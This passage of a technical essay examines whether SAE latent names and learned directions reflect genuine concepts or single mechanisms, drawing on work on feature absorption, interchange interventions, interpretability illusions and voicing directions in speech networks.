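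The scoring models are probably not the main problem, since GPT-5-mini's judgements matched those of people 97.3% of the time in *C²R* (2026). A more demanding test of a name is to write new text from it and check whether the latent activates. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this for a latent that Neuronpedia described as web development instructions, and the new text did not activate it at all. Text written from a narrower description, which mentioned the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. *SAGE* (2025) makes such tests part of the naming process by using language-model agents to propose a description and design sentences to test it.

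A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, does not use a fixed list of latents. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to recover the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that successful recovery shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it explains the activation. A library's shelf mark similarly identifies a book without explaining what is in it.

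### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

Ronge and colleagues examined many of Llama 3.1's coffee latents. The name "mentions of coffee and related terms" fits one latent in layer 18 well. That latent responds to coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When they strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

The "references to coffee" latent in layer 29 actually responds to the letters *coff*. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, the model wrote about a *casket* instead of a *coffin*. The latent thus has a consistent role in input and output, and "words containing *coff*" would describe it better. Similarly, a latent named after Morocco responds to *mor* in *morsel* and *morals*. Coffee is a much more common topic than coffins, so the passages used for naming may have contained nothing to rule out the wrong name. But Ronge and colleagues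 think a better name would not fully solve the problem, because the aim was to find human concepts and a string of letters is not one.

Other latents depend on context in ways their names do not suggest. The latent named "References to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responds to "cup of poison" but not to the word *coffee* on its own. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) looked at latents that respond to a noun but stop responding when an adjective is added. Their names tended to score slightly lower than those of latents that kept responding, although the difference was weak.

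Two latents can have the same name but behave differently. Llama 3.1 has "references to coffee" latents in layers 6, 19 and 29. They respond differently to the same text about coffee, and strengthening them changes the model's output in different ways.

### One concept, several latents

Feature splitting occurs when a concept with one latent in a small SAE has several in a larger one. Ronge and colleagues cite Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, in which an SAE with 1 million latents had one for San Francisco, an SAE with 4 million had two, and an SAE with 34 million had eleven.

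Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for words starting with a small *l* and another for words starting with a capital *L*. Both are easy to recognise, and anyone interested in the letter itself can combine them. The five coffee latents in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 are harder to separate. Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to suit each latent's name, such as "WiFi" for "references to cafés and coffee culture". The latent with the matching name responded most strongly for only two of the five sets of words.

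The number of latents for a concept therefore depends partly on the size of the SAE. Whether an SAE has one latent for San Francisco or eleven, that count does not show how many mechanisms the model has for it.

Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in the model Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It responded to most of them but not to *short*, although the model could spell the word. A separate latent for *short* was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction. When they switched off the *short* latent, the model's preference for S as the first letter fell sharply, but there was no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction.

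The cause is the penalty that keeps most latents at zero. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word *short* contains both at strength 1. An SAE with one latent for each pays a penalty of

λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

It could instead have a latent of length 1 that points halfway between the two directions. At strength √2, this latent gives exactly the same sum, but the penalty is

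λ√2 ≈ 1.41λ

Training therefore favours the combined latent, and the general one has to stay silent on *short* to avoid adding the S twice.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made a specific feature occur only when a more general one did. The general feature was present in 25% of the examples and the specific one in 5%. The latent for the general feature was active only in the 20% without the specific feature, so it missed one case in five. Every example that activated the latent still fitted its name, so reading those examples would not have revealed the missed cases.

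They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. *C²R* is meant to reduce splitting and absorption by changing how the SAE is trained. The Matryoshka SAE makes some groups of latents work without the more specific ones, which tends to keep those groups general. Grindrod reports that this design reduces absorption, but the names of its latents still do not look like a list of basic meanings.

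### No unique set of units

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs would settle on the right latents if they were large enough. The paper calls a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

They tested completeness by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If an added latent improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the activations, it had supplied information the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the latent probably duplicated something the smaller SAE already represented. The results depended largely on whether the smaller SAE already had a latent with a similar direction. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE for GPT-2, 657 had no close match in an SAE half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

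Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first to find out whether latents can be divided. The second SAE described 49,152 latents using combinations of 2,304 "meta-latents", about four for each. The meta-latents for Albert Einstein included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

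A small SAE can miss features, while a larger one can contain latents that combine simpler features. Training for sparsity favours these combinations because a blue square activates two latents if colour and shape have separate ones, but only one if blue squares have their own latent.

The evidence that latents can be divided is incomplete, because the meta-latents accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions. The rest may include something specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues also studied only two language models and none of the largest SAEs. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. Their results are evidence against using SAEs to find such units, but a network could still have a unique set that SAEs fail to recover.

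### Are features the real parts of the computation?

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher, gave the name "strong feature hypothesis" to a view that he thought many colleagues assumed without stating. It holds that a network's whole computation consists of operations on directions, and that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand. If both claims are true, a complete list of features would fully describe the network. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) made this view attractive because researchers kept finding latents in them that people could name and use to steer a model.

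Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions but doubts that they represent everything this way. A person can know how a knight moves in chess without looking up a stored rule, because the knowledge may be spread over many habits and skills. A network's knowledge could also be in how its parts work together, in which case a catalogue of directions would leave it out.

Smith's doubts about the second claim would remain even if every computation used directions. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which has a precise function but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A similar direction in a language model would be hard to name from passages of text. Smith also argues that a latent's meaning depends on how the network uses it. In small models, he found latents that helped track whether a noun was singular or plural, although the passages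 that activated them most strongly suggested something more specific.

The Alignment Forum post about red and blue eggs and cubes takes the more permissive view that a group of similar cases can be a useful feature even if it is not a true building block of the computation. If a network treats all red eggs alike, someone checking its behaviour can test red eggs as a group instead of testing every picture. For this purpose, a name needs to pick out cases that the network handles in the same way. Two SAEs could divide up the cases differently and both be useful.

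Grindrod thinks the features that SAEs find are unlikely to be the parts that make up word meanings, in the way that "royal" and "masculine" might make up "king". A random sample of features from Gemma 2 2B included "references to roofs or roofing materials" and "references to air conditioning systems", neither of which is a basic meaning. The largest SAEs also have far more latents than a language has words. Grindrod instead defends holism, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to one another, and places features in the same network of similarities as the words. This network needs features that can be counted, but there is always another direction between any two. Grindrod replies that we should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning.

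Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think the problem starts with using human words. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" whose activity varied with how positive or negative a text was. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in undiscovered ways. Volenec suggests that phonologists could just as well write "feature 6", which would also remove misleading associations, but Hewitt and colleagues want words that people and models can use in sentences. They taught a model a new word for response length by adjusting only the numbers that represent the word, then used it in prompts to control the length of the answers.

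Hewitt and colleagues accept that a longer description in ordinary English may be possible, but compare using one to having to describe a house every time one wants to mention it. A new word would help with a latent like the one for *coff*, where the familiar word "coffee" creates false expectations. It would not show how many mechanisms are behind a concept, since a model could respond to the new word for length in several ways.

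### What could justify a name?

Phonologists have two kinds of evidence for a feature such as [voice]. It distinguishes words such as *pat* and *bat*, and it takes part in sound patterns such as the English plural. Both depend on how a difference is used in the language, so a measurable difference is not enough on its own. For example, /p/ is aspirated in *pot* but not in *spot*, and this difference does not distinguish words in English.

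Most names for latents have weaker support, because they are based on the text that activates the latent rather than on how the network uses the latent. Ronge and colleagues adopt a stricter definition from the philosopher Freiesleben, under which a part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the concept occurs in the input and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the output. The *coff* latent does not meet this definition as a latent for coffee, though it does under a corrected name.

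For a network, the counterpart of distinguishing words would be distinguishing two inputs that differ in the named property and call for different outputs. A latent that helps to tell them apart has some claim to the name. But with thousands of latents to choose from, some will seem to help by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested the 512 most active latents at one point in a small model to see which carried information about whether a film review was positive. It compared each latent with an artificial copy that had similar statistics but no link of its own to the reviews. Only 129 passed, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. The test shows which latents carry information about sentiment, but not whether the model uses that information or whether "sentiment" is the right name for any of them.

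In a network, the counterpart of a sound pattern would be a later step that treats a whole group of inputs alike. For example, giving the first letter of *short*, *sun* and *sister* requires the same information about each word, so the three belong together for this task. The "starts with S" latent would leave *short* out, but Chanin and colleagues could return it to the group because they tested what the *short* latent contributed to the answer. They could therefore group the words by what the task required, regardless of how the SAE had divided them.

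Sound patterns have an advantage over this kind of evidence because they come from the speakers of a language. Chanin and colleagues chose the spelling task themselves, and a different task might group the same words differently. The case for a name would be stronger if several tasks, chosen without that name in mind, all required the same group of words.

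## Tests of whether a named feature has one mechanism

Even when several tasks support a name, the network may produce what the name describes in more than one way. Suppose researchers have named a direction in a language model "plural subject" because the model predicts *are* when the direction is active and *is* when it is not. The phrase *these keys* marks the plural twice, with *these* and with the ending *-s*. The model could combine the two cues into one quantity that determines the verb, or each cue could affect the verb separately.

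Researchers can test whether a named feature has one mechanism by changing the input, comparing activations, or changing the activations themselves. These tests bear on different claims: that the feature has one origin, that its routes to an outcome share one internal variable, or that all its realisations have the same effect.

### Changing cues one at a time and together

The simplest test uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The researcher gives each cue two values, runs the model on every combination, and records how much more likely the model makes *are* than *is*. Two cues make four phrases, two of them ungrammatical.

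Recording only which verb the model prefers can hide a cue's contribution, as in Lisker's experiment, where removing the vibration from *rabid* hardly changed what listeners reported. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and the difference between two logits is the log-odds of one word against the other. Suppose the log-odds of *are* against *is* start at −1 and each cue adds 2:

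| Phrase | Log-odds of *are* | Preferred verb |
|---|---|---|
| *this key* | −1 | *is* |
| *these key* | +1 | *are* |
| *this keys* | +1 | *are* |
| *these keys* | +3 | *are* |

Removing a single cue from *these keys* does not change the verb, but it lowers the log-odds by 2. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, prefer log-odds for a similar reason. A component that accounts for half the log-odds may never change the model's answer on its own, though three such components together would.

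This test checks the claim of one effect. If *these* added 2 and *-s* added 0.5, the two realisations would have different effects on the verb. Equal effects don't show how many internal variables there are, but a second outcome can help, such as whether the model later writes *they* or *it*. If both outcomes depend on the cues through only one variable, and the log-odds of *are* increase whenever that variable does, then two phrases with equal log-odds for *are* must also have equal log-odds for *they*. If they don't, at least one cue affects the pronoun by another route.

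### The two-by-two design with activations

To find out whether two cues merge inside a listener, Kingston and colleagues compared the diagonals of a square of four sounds. The four phrases allow the same comparison inside a network. At one layer, and at the last position before the verb, let *h* be the average activation vector for phrases like *this key*. Changing *this* to *these* shifts the activations by a vector *a*, and adding *-s* shifts them by *b*:

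| | Without *-s* | With *-s* |
|---|---|---|
| *this* | *h* | *h* + *b* |
| *these* | *h* + *a* | *h* + *a* + *b* |

The phrases with both cues and with neither are |*a* + *b*| apart. The two phrases with one cue each are |*a* − *b*| apart. If *a* and *b* both have length 1, these distances depend only on the angle θ between them, like the diagonals in the listening experiments:

| Cosine of the angle | "Both" to "neither" | "Only *these*" to "only *-s*" |
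|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate directions) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 (partly shared direction) | 1.73 | 1 |
| 1 (one shared direction) | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, *these key* and *this keys* put this part of the network in exactly the same state, so any later step that depends only on this state will respond the same way whichever cue was present. A negative cosine would reverse the inequality, because the cues would partly cancel.

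Real shifts rarely have equal lengths, so the distances alone can mislead. If *a* has length 3, *b* has length 1 and they point the same way, the distances are 4 and 2 instead of 2 and 0. The cosine corrects for this:

cos θ = (|*a* + *b*|² − |*a* − *b*|²) / (4|*a*||*b*|)

Here it gives (16 − 4)/12 = 1, as it should.

The test is easier with a network in one respect, because a researcher can read activations directly and use ordinary phrases instead of barely distinguishable sounds. The researcher can also check whether the shifts simply add. The vector for *these keys* may be *h* + *a* + *b* + *c*, where *c* is whatever the combination contributes beyond the separate cues. If *c* is large, the four points do not form a parallelogram, and a single cosine describes them badly.

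#### Why the test needs several layers and an intervention

The three rows of the table could come from an early, a middle and a late layer of the same network. A cosine of 0 in an early layer does not rule out merging in a later layer. A cosine near 1 in the final layer is weak evidence of a single mechanism, because any system with one output has a shared variable just before it. The layers in between therefore matter most.

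Distances between activations also include differences that later layers ignore. Suppose the activations have two coordinates and only the first affects the verb:

*a* = (0.6, 0.8)

*b* = (0.6, −0.8)

On the first coordinate, each cue adds 0.6, so the distances are |*a* + *b*| = 1.2 and |*a* − *b*| = 0, and the cues merge completely in their effect on the verb. With all coordinates included, the distances are 1.2 and 1.6, which makes the cues seem to work against each other. Cues can also wrongly appear to merge if they share a direction that nothing later in the network uses.

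To separate these cases, a researcher can hold the activations' projection on the shared direction at its value for *this key* and then add each cue to the input. If neither cue now changes the verb, both were acting through that direction. If one still does, it affects the verb by another route, and the direction is not a common internal variable for this outcome.

### Trying a direction in a new context

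Another test is to fit a direction to one realisation and try it on another. A researcher could train a probe to tell *these sheep* from *this sheep*, where only the first word marks the plural, and then test it on *the keys* and *the key*. If the probe fails, that is evidence that the two realisations don't share a direction at that layer.

*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) studies when such a transfer works. It calls the alignment between a concept's directions in different contexts "abstraction". In a network trained on artificial data, the error of a probe fitted in a "red" context and tested in a "blue" one closely followed this alignment. In realistic settings, alignment often rose and fell during training and seldom became perfect, so partial transfer is common and a drop in accuracy is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Removing nonlinear steps improved both alignment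 and transfer in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, so some failures may occur because the network distorts a direction that the realisations share.

A probe can also fail because its cutoff is wrong. If every phrase in the new context lies a little further along the direction, the probe may classify them all as plural, though the direction still separates singular from plural. Refitting only the cutoff would reveal this.

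Even a successful probe may read information that the network does not use. Hu and colleagues describe a similar result in human vision, where researchers could read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised it. Steering is a more direct test, since it measures whether a direction fitted on *sheep* phrases has the same effect on the verb after *the key*.

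### Swapping internal states

An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, replaces some of a network's activations on one input with the corresponding activations from another. Makelov and colleagues give the example of the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher saves one component's activations from the first prompt, then substitutes them while the model runs on the second. If the model now answers "Paris", that component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

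A swap can also involve a single direction. If *v* is a vector of length 1, *h*₁ the activation from the first input and *h*₂ the activation from the second, the new activation is

*h*₂ + (*v*ᵀ*h*₁ − *v*ᵀ*h*₂)*v*

This changes how far the activation points along *v* and leaves everything perpendicular to *v* alone.

A test for a common variable should use two inputs that mark the property differently. For example, *these sheep* marks number on the determiner and *the keys* marks it on the noun. A researcher could copy the value for "plural" from *these sheep* into *the key*, and from *the keys* into *this sheep*. If one variable carries number in both kinds of phrase, these swaps should work as well as swaps between phrases of the same kind. If swaps work within each kind but fail between them, that is evidence against a common variable.

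Causal abstraction extends this idea from one variable to a whole algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The task presents two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. One possible algorithm stores "same" or "different" in a variable for each pair, then compares the two variables. Changing one variable should reverse the answer. A network implements the algorithm if changing the corresponding part of its state always has the same effect as changing the variable. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

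In earlier experiments on a network trained for this task, researchers could not match the variables to groups of individual units. They found a match after rotating the activation space, so the network stored each variable in a direction or set of directions spread over many units. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a variable is stored. To locate it, the researcher has to assign each variable its own block of the network.

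Geiger and colleagues also hold that part of a network represents something only if it can misrepresent it. Mistakes can therefore be evidence of whether a feature has one mechanism. If a single variable carries grammatical number and wrongly encodes a plural subject as singular, we should expect the verb and the pronoun to be wrong together.

### Removing components that have substitutes

Ablation tests whether the network needs a component, but other components may compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose an attention head normally adds 2 to the log-odds of *are*, and removing it lowers them by only 0.5. Later components must have made up the other 1.5. To see this, a researcher has to measure what those components contribute with and without the ablation. Hu and colleagues note that the amount of self-repair varies from one input to another, so an average may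 hide it.

Removing a component mainly tests whether a feature has one origin. If removing one head eliminates the plural signal for *these sheep* but not for *the keys*, the signal arises differently in the two phrases. If the signal survives in both, the head is not its only possible source. But we cannot infer that two sources were active all along, because the second may become active only when the first is removed.

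Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that separates some of these possibilities. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in both halves of its brain predicts which movement it will make. When researchers briefly silenced one half, they disrupted this activity, but it soon recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the wait ended. Either half could maintain the plan and help restore it in the other.

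A similar experiment on a network would remove each component alone and then both together, while measuring the variable they are supposed to feed. If the variable remains after each single removal but disappears after the double one, both components feed it. That would count against a single origin and support a common internal variable. If the variable disappears and the model still produces the right verb, the model has a way to produce it that doesn't depend on that variable.

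### A patch that works through an inactive path

A successful swap might seem to prove that a network uses a direction. Makelov and colleagues show why it does not, using a network with three hidden units that simply copies a number *x* to its output:

hidden units = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = *x*

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third varies with the input and affects the output.

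We can now swap the component along a direction made equally of the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The third unit is still 1, even though the output makes it seem that the swap moved the number from one run to the other. The output changed because the difference in the first unit switched on the second, which the network does not normally use.

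Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They gave the model sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to", which it had to complete with the name that occurs only once, here Mary. Earlier work had found attention heads that signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers that use this signal to copy the other name. Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until swapping activations along it has the intended effect on the output.

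They searched the layer 8 multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of units that had seemed to contribute little to this task, and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. The table gives the average percentage fall in the log-odds of the correct name. A fall of more than 100% means that the model, on average, assigns a higher probability to the wrong name.

| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
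|---|---|---|
| the direction from the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the same direction, minus the part that the next step ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| all activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual stream direction passes both checks. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the part that has no effect on the next step, although swapping that part alone does nothing. The whole block should include any real signal, but swapping it slightly helps the model. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

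Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Swapping the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about 85% in their own earlier work on another model. They regard the low figure as a failure to find any structure. This is a reasonable objection to treating the direction as a success, but a direction that removes nearly half the log-odds could still mislead someone looking for contributions from several components.

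They also argue that the check can reject a genuine direction. In the three-unit network, swapping the third unit from 5 into 1 correctly gives 5, but the swap gives only 1.8 after they remove the part of this direction that cannot affect the output. Rescaling the shortened direction to length 1 brings the output back to 5. It does the same for the misleading direction, because only one direction in this network can affect the output, so the check fails to single out the third unit with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden activations would exchange the directions' roles. Their evidence from GPT-2 is stronger, since it includes the results for the whole block and for random weights.

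In the plural example, a search could find a direction that controls the verb for both cues only because the swap itself creates the connection, even though the model normally has no such common variable.

### Many explanations for one network

Several explanations can also pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, learned "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

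They first looked for parts of the network that could do the whole task alone, and found 85. They could interpret the units of each part as logical steps in 535.8 ways on average, or more than 45,000 ways in total. They then started from the algorithm instead and tested only two candidates. For both, they found ways to match the algorithm's steps to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, 159 in total.

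Even the number of routes can depend on the description. Two ways to calculate "exclusive or" are

(*A* or *B*) and not (*A* and *B*)

(*A* and not *B*) or (*B* and not *A*)

Suppose one description of a network passes both inputs through the same steps, and a second gives each input a separate route. If both descriptions fitted the network equally well, its "exactly one" feature would have one mechanism on the first description and two on the second.

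The median number of explanations in the first kind of search rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had to use its units more efficiently. These are toy networks, and nobody can enumerate the explanations of a large language model. Still, in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers alone.

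They suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control the network. But two explanations that make the same predictions for every tested input may make different predictions for an untested realisation of the feature, and the number of mechanisms matters most in those cases.

### Maps that fit too easily

Causal abstraction needs a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. If researchers allow any map, the test becomes trivial. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network that performs a task and any algorithm for that task, some map matches the two. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal states, and that for each possible output, every layer has a state that leads to it.

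Roughly, a flexible enough map can recover the whole input from the activations, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and generate activations that produce this output. The map then does the calculation that researchers hoped to find in the network.

This also happened in practice when Sutter and colleagues used the Mary and John task on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. A nonlinear map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, but accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names they had not used to fit the map. With linear maps, this accuracy followed the model's performance more closely as the model learned the task.

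Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps one allows, and they connect the choice of maps to generalisation and prediction. For a named feature, the most relevant test of generalisation would be to fit the map without one entire realisation, such as one way of marking the plural, and then test it on that realisation. A map fitted to every way of marking the plural may contain a separate rule for each.

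Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the problem remains even when the search is restricted to linear maps. They tested whether the model Pythia 1B could appear to choose between *is* and *are* based on the subject's gender. English verbs do not agree with gender, so a competent model of English should not choose this way. But they found a linear map under which swapping the subject's gender changed the model's preference for a singular or plural verb. The map connected a direction that distinguishes men from women to an unrelated direction that steers the verb. Unlike the inactive unit in the toy network, both directions may have ordinary uses.

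They found a less obvious case in two-digit addition. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and researchers had proposed that it might have a variable for carrying the one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and a linear map could make such swaps work. But removing the two dimensions the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The paper acknowledges that self-repair could conceal a larger role. Stronger evidence against such a variable is that the same carry information could also steer the answer by amounts other than ten, when a real carry in the tens column should change it by exactly ten.

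The angle between two directions can also be a sign that a feature is false. For the ordinary agreement between *keys* and *are*, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects could line up with the one that changed the verb, but for the false features the corresponding directions were at right angles. The paper does not require a right angle in every case, so a smaller angle would not prove that a feature is genuine.

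### How far a result reaches

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, match each kind of evidence to the claim it can support. Observing activations can show that they are associated with behaviour. An intervention can show how a change affects a measure of behaviour over a set of prompts, usually on average. It is much harder to verify what the model would have done on one particular prompt under an intervention nobody performed.

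An average can hide a mixture of realisations, so researchers should report swap and ablation results separately for each one. An accuracy of 80% could mean that swaps work fairly well for every kind of phrase, or that they always work for four kinds and never for a fifth.

Hu and colleagues add that researchers should state what they think a component does and derive predictions that would not follow from rival accounts, including where an effect will appear and what will stay the same. If a direction encodes the subject's number, changing it after *the key* should affect the verb and a later pronoun, but not the tense. The same should hold after *Anna and Ben*, which is plural without *these* or *-s*.

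## Voicing inside neural networks trained on speech

Speech networks such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM learn from recordings without labels for which consonants are voiced. Training hides short stretches of sound, and the network learns to predict them from the sound before and after. Linguists can label voicing in the same recordings and phoneticians can measure its cues, so researchers can compare the phonologist's label directly with a direction in a network.

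### Arithmetic with speech sounds

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, studied large versions of all three networks. Each has about 300 million parameters, was trained only on English, and produces one activation vector for every 20 milliseconds of sound. The researchers averaged these vectors over each speech sound in TIMIT, which has recordings of 630 English speakers, and VoxAngeles, which has recorded words from 95 other languages.

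The PanPhon labels gave 236 sets of four sounds in TIMIT and 468 in VoxAngeles that should fit an equation like [b] ≈ [p] + ([d] − [t]). The sets cover 19 phonological features, so the scores are not specific to voicing. About two thirds of the VoxAngeles sets include a sound that does not occur in the English data.

An equation counted as a success if its result was closer to a real [b] than a random different sound was, but less close than another recording of [b]:

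cos(different sound) < cos(result of the equation) < cos(same sound)

The baselines were two kinds of spectral features, mel spectrograms and MFCCs, which need no trained network. The table shows each network's best layer.

| Representation | TIMIT | VoxAngeles |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCCs | 19% | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

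Only WavLM did as well on the other languages as on English. HuBERT's score fell by half, although it is the same size as WavLM and was trained by a similar method. Choi and colleagues cannot say what causes the differences between the networks.

### A lenient rule

A network could pass this test without any direction for voicing. Suppose each stop's vector is the sum of a part *s* that all stops share and a part *u* of its own, where all the parts have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Then

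[p] + [d] − [t] = *s* + *u*(p) + *u*(d) − *u*(t)

This vector has length 2, [b] has length √2, and they share only *s*, so their cosine is 1/(2√2), or about 0.35. Any other stop has a cosine of 0.5 with [b]. If one random sound in five is a stop and the rest have nothing in common with [b], a random sound's average cosine with [b] is only 0.1. The equation succeeds because its result is a stop, even though nothing in this network represents voicing.

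The low baseline scores suggest that the test is hard, but they depend on how the researchers prepared the sound. When the researchers cut each speech sound out of the recording before computing the MFCCs, the baseline scores rose to 67% on TIMIT and 50% on VoxAngeles. These scores are higher than wav2vec 2.0's on both collections and HuBERT's on VoxAngeles, but still far below WavLM's.

A second test by Choi and colleagues is more convincing. It compares the differences themselves, such as [b] − [p] and [d] − [t], with differences between mismatched sounds. Subtracting cancels the shared part *s*, so my invented network would fail this test.

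The speech networks again did better than the baselines, although only 36 of the TIMIT sets and 112 of the VoxAngeles sets were suitable for this test. The networks' best results tended to come from their middle layers.

### What is in the voicing direction?

The voicing direction, *v*, is the average for voiced consonants minus the average for voiceless ones. Subtracting averages produces a vector for any division of the recordings, even an arbitrary one, so the existence of *v* is not evidence that the network represents voicing. Getting that evidence requires testing whether *v* distinguishes voiced from voiceless sounds that were not included in the averages, and whether adding *v* changes a sound as the label predicts.

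The averages also mix voicing with other properties. The voiced consonants include [m], [n] and [l], while the voiceless ones include [s] and [f], so *v* overlaps with the directions for nasal consonants and for sonorants, which are sounds made with freely flowing air.

Vectors based on one pair of sounds, such as [b] and [p], typically had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the vector based on all the sounds. A random sample of 256 examples from each group reproduced the full vector almost exactly, so a shortage of recordings cannot be the reason. Choi and colleagues suggest that the cosine is low because the sounds in a pair often differ in several features. That would not explain a low cosine for [b] and [p], which differ only in [voice], but the mix of sounds averaged into the full vector might.

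Two vectors that are each at 60 degrees to *v* (a cosine of 0.5) could be identical or as much as 120 degrees apart. The angles between [b] − [p], [d] − [t] and [z] − [s] would be more useful for finding out whether voicing has one direction.

### Steering a consonant

Choi and colleagues then multiplied *v* by a number λ between −5 and 5 and added it to WavLM's final-layer vectors for a single consonant. They turned the resulting vectors back into sound with a vocoder, a separate network they had trained for this purpose. When λ was zero, the acoustic measurements barely changed, so the vocoder introduced little error.

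Over 3,000 altered utterances, a higher λ went with a lower spectral centre of gravity. We would expect this if *v* adds vocal fold vibration, which has most of its energy at low frequencies. The effect levelled off for consonants that were already voiced. The effect also appeared in VoxAngeles when the researchers computed *v* from some languages and tested it on others, which is good evidence that *v* transfers between languages. Directions computed from MFCCs had little or no consistent effect.

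The centre of gravity is the only quantity measured for voicing across many sounds, and it was also used to measure stridency, the hiss of sounds like [s]. Vibration lowers the centre of gravity, but so does reducing hiss or aspiration, so we cannot tell from these measurements which cue changed.

The evidence about VOT consists of spectrograms of one [b] at seven values of λ. Vibration starts earlier as λ increases, extending into the closure at large values, and starts later when λ is negative. Choi and colleagues did not measure pitch or closure length.

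Steering through a vocoder also differs from steering a language model, because the vocoder is not part of WavLM. The result shows that another network can use *v* to produce a different sound, but it does not show that WavLM uses *v* in its own predictions.

*Represented but Ignored* (2026) avoids this problem by testing models that answer questions about recordings. Information about the speaker's prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech) was present in a late layer, but the answers reflected only part of it. Adding a direction based on class averages shifted the answers, as did substituting an internal state from another real recording. Researchers could add a voicing direction and ask such a model whether the word was *pat* or *bat*.

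### An experiment that would measure several cues

A fuller steering experiment would add the same *v* to many voiceless stops and measure VOT, vibration during the closure, closure length, the burst, and pitch and F1 at the start of the next vowel. Much of this measurement can be automated. *wav2VOT* (Tanner, Sonderegger and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that estimates VOT, closure length and how the burst is realised, and *Dr.VOT* (2019) measures negative as well as positive VOT. Someone should check a sample by hand, because wav2VOT is built on a speech network.

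English and Spanish /p/ at the start of a word would make a good comparison. To become a typical /b/ of its own language, an English /p/ mainly has to lose its long VOT, while a Spanish /p/ has to gain vibration before the release. Different accounts of *v* therefore predict different results:

| What *v* represents | Effect on English /p/ | Effect on Spanish /p/ |
|---|---|---|
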